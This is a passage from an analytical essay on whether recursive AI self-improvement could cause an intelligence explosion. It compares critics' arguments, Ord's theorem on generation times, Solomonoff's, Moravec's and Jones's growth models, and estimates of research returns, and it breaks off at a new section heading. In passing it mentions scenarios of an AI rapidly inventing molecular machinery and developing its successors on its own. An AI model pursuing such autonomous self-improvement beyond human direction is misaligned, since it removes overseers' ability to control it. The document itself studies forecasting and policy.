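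The chess data support Felten's argument less than they appear to, because they use the Elo scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about 1.8. A rating that rises in a straight line therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. If chess ability were measured by those odds, exponential inputs would produce exponential results.

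Walsh had already warned that exponential growth on one scale can be linear on another. Felten's model needs a scale that measures how much a machine contributes to designing the next one, and Elo ratings don't measure that. Felten acknowledged that nobody could know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, though he found similar diminishing returns very plausible. He thought people who expect an explosion should explain why machine design would be different.

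These models made the dispute more precise but did not settle it. By then, critics and proponents mostly disagreed about the value of one quantity. Naam's, Benthall's and Felten's equations would all produce an explosion if the returns were higher, and Bostrom's would produce none if resistance rose quickly enough.

### From models to data

Later critics relied more on evidence about real research. The philosopher David Thorstad's 2024 critique drew on economists' findings that each new advance in many fields now takes much more research effort. These findings are better evidence for a rate limit than Allen and Greaves had offered when they proposed their brake. Naam's more recent work likewise compares AI's measured progress with the growth in companies' spending on it.

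*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that no one had ever observed an AI system improve itself autonomously for a sustained period. As further evidence of diminishing returns, it cited yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains would have shrunk as the best models approached full marks even if AI progress hadn't slowed.

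His broader claim was close to step 3 of the objection, and it is only as strong as the expectation that an explosion would have early signs. If Christiano is right that mediocre self-improvement comes first, the absence of any acceleration would be good evidence that an explosion is not near. Yudkowsky thought a loop might have hardly any visible effect until shortly before it took off, in which case the absence of acceleration would be much weaker evidence. On Christiano's view, any acceleration that did appear would weaken the objection.

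In 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert drew on his own experience of training models to argue that there would be no fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he listed three conditions for an explosion: AI has to keep producing better AI, each generation has to bring larger gains than the last, and the loop has to run without losing efficiency. He accepted that models already help to improve models, but he expected enough friction to make progress "more linear than exponential", and used Allen's complexity brake to explain why.

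Lambert's first source of friction is that AI is best at improving one score at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalled that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs, caused excitement during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at other things.

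Another source is that large numbers of AI agents get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some can direct thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job must be done one step at a time, unlimited extra workers can make the whole job at most ten times as fast. Finally, people inside a company will keep arguing over which projects get its computers, though Lambert considers this a fairly minor obstacle.

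A reader replied that models would soon generate unlimited useful training data from mathematics, and that this would outweigh the complexity. Mathematics has advanced quickly since then, as Patel emphasises. But Lambert had already accepted that AI would do very well where success is easy to score, so this progress doesn't directly counter his argument.

The frictions Lambert describes are good reasons to expect a slower loop, but they give weaker support to his forecast of linear progress. Suppose a loop would double a system's capability every year, but friction wastes half of each gain. Capability still grows by 50% a year, which is exponential. For growth to be linear, friction has to waste a larger share of the gain as systems become more capable. Lambert does expect losses to rise as companies use more agents and compute, but he doesn't estimate how quickly.

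Later in 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two kinds of improvement loop in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In "weak recursion", people use a technology to make better versions of it, as metalworkers used iron tools to make more and stronger iron. In "strong recursion", the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks weak recursion has been common throughout history and strong recursion has never happened.

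METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball accepted this as good evidence of weak recursion but asked who was specifying the tasks, and suspected it was usually people. METR was confident that extra computing power for training did not explain the speedup. Ball replied that companies had also greatly increased the computing power they use to run models, which much AI research depends on. He described weak recursion as "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal", so money limits how fast it can proceed.

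Ball's distinction helps show who is in control, but it does not separate fast loops from slow ones. A company whose staff chose the goals each week and left the rest to AI would have only weak recursion, yet its models might improve very quickly. Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen. The spending limit he describes could slow a takeoff, but only if the compute a company can afford grows more slowly than its AI's ability to use it.

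### The time each test takes

None of these critics relied mainly on a minimum generation time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) comes closer, arguing that a very intelligent system still has to test its ideas and that intelligence does not make a physical test run faster.

In his model, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis straight away. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is therefore:

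β + (1 − β)r

An ordinary agent might have a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent finds one only about 1.7 times as fast, because guessing already works well. If hardly any are productive, its advantage approaches a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of β, but never exceeds it, however difficult the problem.

Luuk also ran simulations in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. He concluded that a superintelligence could be far better than people at choosing experiments and still need months or years to make major physical discoveries. This is a serious problem for scenarios such as Yudkowsky's, in which an AI quickly invents molecular machinery.

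The ninefold figure is less informative, because it follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. No agent in the model can have a β above 1, invent a quicker test, or become more intelligent during a run. The simulations therefore show how waiting for results slows a clever agent, but they contain no improvement loop.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run quickly and in parallel. Much of AI research is digital, so his argument applies less to the improvement loop than to what an AI could do in the physical world afterwards. But while trying an idea on a toy model may take minutes, a full training run can take months, so the shortest generation time depends on how often the loop has to wait for slow tests.

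## How long one turn of the loop takes

The objection's first step is that a near-instant takeoff requires a rate of improvement that rises without limit. In August 2026 Ord worked out when an improvement loop can grow like that, and found that it depends mostly on the loop's generation time, the time one full turn takes. He separates singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, from super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Most earlier models did not distinguish the two.

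### Smooth growth and growth in steps

Most mathematical models of the loop treat progress as smooth. With A for some measure of AI capability, and k and m as constants, they use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = kA^m

As with Bostrom's equation, growth is exponential if m is 1 and reaches infinity in a finite time if m is above 1. Bostrom's case of falling resistance has an m of 2. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that m need only be slightly above 1. If A starts at 1 and k is 1, A becomes infinite at time 1 when m is 2, and at time 100 when m is 1.01.

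The equation assumes that every gain, however small, immediately contributes to the next one. AI companies can't work that way, because a better training method doesn't produce better AI researchers until someone has trained a model with it.

The delay makes a large difference. With m = 2, k = 1 and time measured in years, capability in the smooth equation starts at 1 and becomes infinite after exactly one year. If gains instead take effect only at the end of each year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. If they take effect at the end of each month, capability reaches about 7 after a year and nearly six million after eighteen months. Neither sequence ever becomes infinite, because each turn adds a finite amount and only finitely many turns fit into any period.

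Smooth equations can also give super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite, though only a narrow range of them do. Moravec's example was dA/dt = A(1 + log A). If A starts at 1, it reaches about 6 at time 1, 595 at time 2 and 194 million at time 3. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Ord found that in loops with separate turns, super-exponential growth normally stays finite.

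### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn and Aₙ the capability after it. Ord proved that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The lengths of all the turns, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level.

In symbols, growth is singular if and only if ΣTₙ < ∞ and Aₙ → ∞.

If the turns take infinite time in total, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the total is finite, infinitely many turns happen within that time, and they take capability past every level.

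Growth can be singular, reaching infinity in finite time, only if the turns shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total is the harmonic series, which grows without limit, so growth can't be singular even if each turn multiplies capability by an enormous and rising factor. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and growth is singular even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to capability. So larger gains can't make up for turns that shrink too slowly, at least if the question is whether growth is singular.

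Researchers at real companies keep looking for better methods while the next model trains, so their work doesn't divide neatly into turns. Ord allows for this with a continuous equation in which the current rate of improvement depends on how capable AI was a fixed time ago. The result is the same, because if that delay is three months, progress over the next three months depends only on levels that AI has already reached, all of which are finite.

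A measure of AI progress could also go to infinity in a model without any AI being superintelligent. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system is perfectly reliable at the tasks in question. He thinks METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, behaves in much the same way.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

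*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives the classic example of turns that shrink fast enough. In Ord's simplified version, people double the speed of computers every two years until AI takes over the work. The first doubling after that still takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take place within four years of AI taking over.

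Solomonoff's own model was about the price of computing, which he took to halve every four years. Once there was as much AI labour in computer science as human labour, he expected the halving time to fall to two years. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with the human one counting as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. His equations were:

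dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = (ln 2 / 4)c

In the first, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper sooner. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years if R was 1, 11.11 years if it was 0.1, and 21.51 years if it was 0.01, so cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

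He didn't expect an actual infinity. He wrote that infinities like this usually show where the equations stop being valid, and settled for predicting at least hundredfold growth in the 11-year case. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor.

Moravec had proposed a similar model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In it, each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people do the research at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research instead, and work faster as their speed increases, that speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

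He called the assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often replace old ones instead of adding to them. But weakening it changed the result less than he expected. Growth still reached infinity in a finite time when computing power rose only with the square of knowledge, and became exponential when the two rose in proportion.

In both men's equations, a discovery improves computers immediately, whereas actual chips take time to design and manufacture. Ord's version of the example still reaches infinity when the loop runs in separate turns, but only because it lets the time needed for a new generation of chips fall to days, then seconds, then less.

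### Fast growth with a shortest turn

If every turn takes at least a month, infinitely many turns take infinite time, so singular growth is impossible. Growth can still be super-exponential if each turn improves the system by a larger percentage than the one before. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continues, the monthly growth rate rises without limit, and the system is about 310 times as capable after a year.

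Forecasts often give a doubling time instead of a generation time (the length of one turn), which obscures the difference between the two. A turn that takes a month and makes a system 16 times as capable contains four doublings, so the doubling time is about a week. If each turn contains more doublings than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while turns stay the same length.

In the simple model in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep to that schedule, a company needs either two-week turns of the loop or longer turns that each bring several doublings. Either would fit the model, though they would be very different things to achieve.

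A shortest turn could also give much tamer growth. If each turn adds the same fixed amount, capability ends up rising in a straight line. If each multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible, and describes four phases that an explosion of this kind would go through:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
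2. AI takes over more of the work and the turns get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The turns reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially again, at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

To see how much the minimum length of a turn matters, suppose each turn doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later turn takes half as long as the one before until turns reach that minimum.

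| Shortest possible turn | Time for ten turns (1,024-fold gain) | Time for twenty turns (about a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 24 months | 24 months |
| One month | 28.5 months | 38.5 months |
| Six months | 66 months | 126 months |
| Turns never shorten | 120 months | 240 months |

If turns have no minimum length, the timing matches Bostrom's case of falling resistance, and turns 11 through 20 take less than a day in total. A one-month minimum rules out infinitely many turns in a finite time, but it adds only four and a half months to the time needed for a thousandfold gain. With a six-month minimum, the same gain takes more than five years.

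The one-month minimum has a larger effect on the end of the process. Going from 16 times the starting capability to 1,024 times takes about six weeks with no minimum and six months with it. Those extra months would come when people most needed time to test each new system, though capability would still double every month.

### How long the stages of AI development take

The minimum time for a turn depends on the work it involves. The longest computation is usually pretraining, the main part of a training run, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson put a leading model's training run at about three months and the gap between such models at one to two years. A comment on the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* also puts large runs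 at up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3 (2024) as an example.

Smaller models take less time. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose computing cost about €500,000. The main training phase took 23 days on up to 512 chips. Training on long texts took about 20 hours, a further training stage took seven days, and other steps took around ten days. If these came one after another, the whole process took about six weeks.

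The research organisation Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects the trend to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

This limit comes from a trade-off. A company that has to finish a model by a fixed date must use the methods and chips it has when the training run begins. Starting later gives it better methods and chips but less time to train. If together these improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year. At these rates, the best length is 8.6 months.

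The same formula suggests that runs would get shorter in an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, becoming three times as efficient every five weeks or so, the best run length would fall to about one month. The recent lengthening is therefore weak evidence that runs have a long minimum length. Companies have chosen longer runs because they get more training out of the same chips, and could choose shorter ones if progress sped up.

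But shorter runs require larger gains in training efficiency. Davidson points out that a company can use a doubling of efficiency to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. In the worked example with no minimum, the company has to train a better model in half the time in every turn. If its stock of chips stays the same, training fills the whole turn, and capability means effective compute, then efficiency has to quadruple each time. By the tenth run, it has to be about 260,000 times as high as in the first. With a one-month minimum, about 6,000 times is enough.

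Davidson also estimated that retraining would make the acceleration in a software-driven explosion take about 20% longer. His rough central guess was that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, and halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling.

That estimate assumes runs have been getting shorter all along. In Davidson's spreadsheet model, AI research instead becomes fully automated while a run still takes 100 or 30 days. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

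| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concluded that retraining wouldn't stop an explosion but would probably prevent one from finishing within ten months, unless training runs had already become shorter or companies found large gains that needed no retraining. He called the work a rough research note. Its model sets no minimum time for turning better methods into a better AI model, so it still ends in an infinity. A minimum would lengthen every estimate that includes retraining, mainly by slowing the last few doublings.

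After pretraining, developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and software adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. For the 30-billion-parameter version of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a Cantonese language model, the main reinforcement stage took 76.4 hours. A typical step lasted just under 15 minutes, including about 13 minutes in which the model wrote answers. The answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and waiting for these took up most of the time.

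These delays are hard to remove by adding chips, because a language model writes each answer one token at a time. A company could generate more answers in parallel, but it would still have to wait for the longest one, and each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Faster chips or shorter answers would reduce the delay, but harder tasks, such as research projects that take an AI several hours, would make each step longer.

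AI agents can already carry out some of this later training themselves. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten agents 72 hours and up to 500 chip-hours to improve a model it had trained earlier. Eight narrowed the gap to a comparison model from Nvidia. Some of the gain may have come from longer answers, since the typical answer from the model that improved most grew from 61 tokens to 508. The result suggests that three days is enough for some improvement, but it doesn't show how short a turn could be, because the researchers chose the 72-hour limit.

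The coding company Cursor has a much quicker process. In March 2026 it described training its Composer model on how people were using it, with a new version every five hours, which would allow almost 150 versions a month. But each version is a small adjustment to an existing model, and there is no reason to expect gains anywhere near a doubling.

The quickest changes are to the harness, the software around a model. Ord estimates that one turn of a loop making these changes takes seconds. But he thinks a fixed model that kept redesigning its own harness would soon run out of improvements, since everything else about the AI would stay the same.

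Hardware is at the other extreme, since new chips take years. Ord says that a loop could take decades if it involved a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Building more of the same hardware is also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030 at recent growth rates, but around 2035 with these delays.

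AI development therefore has no single generation time. A company can update a harness many times within one reinforcement learning run, and finish several such runs before the next pretraining run ends. The fast loops set the pace until they stop bringing useful gains, after which further progress has to wait for a slower stage. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

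### Which claims about speed need an unbounded rate

Generation times must approach zero only if capability is to pass every finite level by some date. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on the subject believes this will happen. People who use equations that reach infinity at a finite time usually expect them to fit for a while and then fail, so showing that capability can't become infinite changes their forecasts little.

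A thousandfold gain in a day doesn't require infinite growth, since ten doublings or one enormous gain would be enough. Ten doublings in a day would require turns far shorter than any known process for training a substantially better model. A single enormous gain would be a discontinuity, which an argument about how long each turn takes can't rule out. Harness changes can be made within a day, but they would have to keep producing large gains from an otherwise unchanged model. Current evidence therefore counts against a takeoff in hours or days, mainly because the important stages take weeks or months.

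It counts much less against the year or two that most forecasts since 2024 describe. In the worked example, a loop whose turns each take at least 1 month becomes a thousand times as capable in under two and a half years, and the first turn takes 12 months of that. If the first turn took 3 months and the rest followed the same pattern, the whole gain would take about 12.5 months.

Some claims about fast takeoff don't require progress to keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup stayed at ten, companies would make a decade of ordinary progress every year. Ord thinks this alone could bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, though he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause one.

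We could learn a good deal about the next year or two by measuring a few turns, but not whether growth is singular, because Ord's conditions concern every later turn as well. To rule out a thousandfold gain in that time, critics would have to show that turns can't get much shorter than several months, or that each one brings too little improvement.

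## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Even a fast improvement loop achieves little if each turn brings much less than the one before. The usual reason to expect such diminishing returns is that researchers find the easy ideas first. But better AI software also does the work of more researchers, which works against diminishing returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says an explosion depends on whether "the drag of diminishing returns" or "the push of recursive self-improvement" is stronger. Economists can compare the two with a growth model that predates modern AI.

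### Jones's growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues uses a version of it. As Ord writes it, the central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

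λ measures how much effort researchers waste by working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate halves each time technology doubles, so technology improves in a straight line. If β is 0.5, the rate halves each time technology quadruples.

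With a fixed number of researchers, any positive β rules out even steady exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to an exponentially growing population, which better technology had supported. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate (λ/β)n. It therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, and this ratio is r, the returns to research.

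### When AI does the research

In Jones's model, technology adds researchers only by supporting more people. AI software can add them directly. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute used for research. If AI does all the work, the amount of research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

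dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this reduces to the equation Chan and colleagues used, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.4, and a company's AI does the work of 1,000 researchers. When its software doubles in efficiency, the same chips do the work of 2,000. Because of duplicated effort, this speeds up research by only 41%, but ideas have also become 32% harder to find. Overall, progress is about 7% faster, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time.

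Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. In this example his r is 1.1, while λ/β is 1.25. Each is above 1 whenever the other is, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but their values are not interchangeable.

A similar loop may have occurred before, with people instead of AI. Ord cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer on population and technology over the last million years. Kremer found that growth sped up as the population grew, and his equations for this produced singular growth. The pattern ended in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. So a loop of this kind can speed up for a very long time and then stop for a reason unrelated to how hard ideas are to find.

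### How much a small difference matters

The table shows what happens when λ − β is slightly above zero, exactly zero or slightly below. One unit of time is how long the first doubling takes, so if software first doubles in six months, 10 units are five years.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,024-fold gain | Time for about a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | About 7% shorter | 7.5 | 11.2 |
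| 0 | The same | 10 | 20 |
| −0.1 | About 7% longer | 13.9 | 41.8 |

The three loops still look fairly similar after a thousandfold gain in software efficiency, as they did for small values of p in Bostrom's equation, but they differ much more after a millionfold gain. If λ − β is +0.1, efficiency reaches infinity after about 15 units, whereas at −0.1 its growth keeps slowing down.

It would be hard to tell early on which of these loops a company was in. After one doubling, the pace of progress would be up or down by 7%. After five, it would be up by 41% or down by 29%, but the software would already be 32 times as efficient. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to estimate λ and β from past data, and the errors in such estimates can easily be larger than 0.1.

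The ratio r also leaves out how quickly the loop speeds up. Chan and colleagues used averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an r of about 1.39. Their λ is surprisingly high, because duplicated effort should keep it at or below 1. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. One possible explanation is that the researchers' compute grew along with their numbers, so the gains attributed to the researchers came partly from chips.

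If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is about 0.72, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. But if λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, r is just below 1 and progress never speeds up. The paper's result is therefore more fragile than its average r suggests.

### Research productivity outside AI

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity, defined as a field's growth rate divided by the number of researchers producing that growth, and found that it had fallen almost everywhere they looked. EIG, an American think-tank, adds that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

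"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is often cited as a clear example of ideas getting harder to find, and it is one. But an 18-fold increase in effort is only about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled roughly 20 times over those four decades. That is about 5 doublings of transistor count for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 5.

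So ideas can get harder to find even when r is far above 1. If chips could have done all the research on better chips, and nothing else had limited progress, this loop would have sped up a great deal. Critics who argue that the loop slows down need to show that β is larger than λ. Evidence that each advance takes more work than the last shows only that β is above zero.

Bloom and his co-authors' figures for the whole American economy give an r of roughly a third, which is much less favourable to an explosion. But Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that productivity growth may have slowed because good ideas have become harder to sell. If so, the figures are too pessimistic for AI research, since a company can use a better training method itself without having to sell it.

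These cases range from about 0.3 to about 5, so they are weak evidence about which side of 1 AI research is on. Estimates for software are more relevant.

### Estimates for software

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways to estimate the model's parameters. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by that of research effort, as in the chip example. More elaborate methods fit the whole equation to the data and give a range of plausible values. For the chess program Stockfish, their estimate of r was about 0.8. Felten had also used chess as his example of weak returns, but an estimate this close to 1 supports his side only modestly.

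In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the research effort behind it had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which in their model means that r is above 1 and a fully automated loop would speed up.

The two studies agree more than this suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that both find software progress would slow down if research labour stayed fixed, which means ideas do get harder to find in software. It is unclear whether AI labour would grow fast enough to make up for this.

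Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much an explosion would speed up AI progress in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They ran their model many times, varying r between 0.4 and 3.6 along with other uncertain quantities. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

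A fast year doesn't require r to be above 1, so these probabilities can be high even though r has a wide range and many of its values are below 1. Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year until full automation makes research ten times as fast. If λ − β is then −0.1, progress slows with every doubling, but efficiency still doubles almost eight times in the first year. It doubles ten times if λ − β is zero and about 16 times if it is +0.1. The initial jump in research speed matters more for that year than whether the loop speeds up afterwards, but r matters more the longer the loop runs.

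### Estimates from 2026

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* in November 2026, and Smith (2026) summarises it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Garicano and Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of the improvement loop, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

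This conclusion is reasonable but limited. Moore's law also required ever more research, and its r was about 5. Whether each unit of progress takes more resources than the last also depends on the unit. Suppose each extra point on some index of AI ability takes 20% more compute than the one before. That could happen even if ideas were as easy to find as ever, so the increase would be a poor measure of β.

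Cunningham and colleagues approached the problem differently and asked whether today's loop, in which people still do much of the work, is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They treat it as two loops. In one, better algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next ones. In the other, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps to find new algorithms. Progress speeds up on its own if the two effects add up to more than 1:

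(effect of algorithms on finding algorithms) + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on finding algorithms) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the simple model, the first elasticity is 1 − β, and the product of the other two is λ, because doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour.

The link from algorithms to ability could be weaker than that. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and progress speeds up. But if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises useful AI ability by only 0.8%, the sum is 0.98 and progress slows down. Estimates of r that assume a perfect link are therefore too high if some of the efficiency gain doesn't make AI better at research.

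Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition is met only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents appears to be about 9%, but it has been rising. They call this a rough calculation, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, a kind of evidence that METR has found unreliable.

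Their result is compatible with Eth and Davidson's. An AI that writes code while people choose the experiments strengthens the loop much less than one that does everything. So the loop can be too weak to sustain itself now and still speed up after full automation, if r is above 1.

### Why the estimates differ

How researchers measure effort and progress can change whether r comes out above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings.

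If the number of researchers doubled every year over that period, effort doubled seven times and r is about 1.35. But one could instead measure effort by the compute available for experiments. World Commerce Review cites an estimate that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, effort would have doubled 12 times in seven years, and r would be about 0.8. This is only an illustration, because the growth rate for researchers is invented and the rate for compute is extended to cover all seven years, but it shows how the same progress can support opposite conclusions.

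The measure of progress is uncertain too. Training a system to GPT-2's level is a narrow test, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would include what models can do after training. It would also have to account for algorithms that help large models more than small ones. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives two examples that help only at large scale, the transformer and mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network.

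The simple model holds compute fixed, but some past gains in efficiency may have been possible only because companies had bought enough chips to benefit from new methods. If so, past data overstate how much software would improve without more chips, and the true value of r might be below 1 even where the estimate is slightly above it.

AI companies hold much of the information that would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they split their research budgets between staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Even a rough breakdown of spending would help, because it would show how much of the growth in effort came from researchers and how much from chips.

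### Why r could change

Even a perfect estimate of r for the past might not hold for long, because the equation treats λ and β as constants and there are several reasons to expect them to change.

λ may fall when the number of researchers becomes very large. Past estimates come from research communities made up of people. If a company with 2,000 researchers suddenly had the equivalent of 20 million, its workforce would have doubled about 13 times. If Lambert's argument in Interconnects about friction between agents is right, λ is lower for millions of agents than for thousands of people. It's possible to imagine the opposite, since copies of one AI might share results better than people do, but nobody has run a research programme of that size.

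β could rise as software approaches the best that is physically or mathematically possible. Nobody knows how far away that is. One estimate, based on scaling formulas that came out of DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla, involves an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts it. If the limit is very distant, β might stay roughly constant through many doublings, and if it is close, past data would give little warning. β could also fall for a while if someone discovered a new approach with many easy improvements left to find.

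A loop whose returns fall steadily could still make software much more efficient. Suppose λ − β starts at +0.2 and drops by 0.04 with each doubling of efficiency. Progress speeds up for five doublings, levels off for one and then slows down. It returns to its original pace after 11 doublings, when software is 2,048 times as efficient. Those 11 doublings take about 8.4 times as long as the first one. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change in roughly this way, and think that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

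Jones's equation assumes a fixed power of A, so any growth faster than exponential has to reach infinity in finite time. Equations with a logarithm, like Moravec's, can grow faster than exponentially without doing so. Data from a few doublings could fit either kind of equation about equally well, even though they imply very different outcomes later.

Finally, these models mostly describe AI getting cheaper to run rather than more intelligent. If A doubles, a company has twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the company could also use its researchers to make AI more intelligent. It would presumably do so when that brought faster progress. This is a good reason to think the simple model could underestimate the loop, but nobody can say by how much without better measurements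 of the returns to making AI researchers more intelligent.

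## Whether experiments, computing power and data hold the loop back

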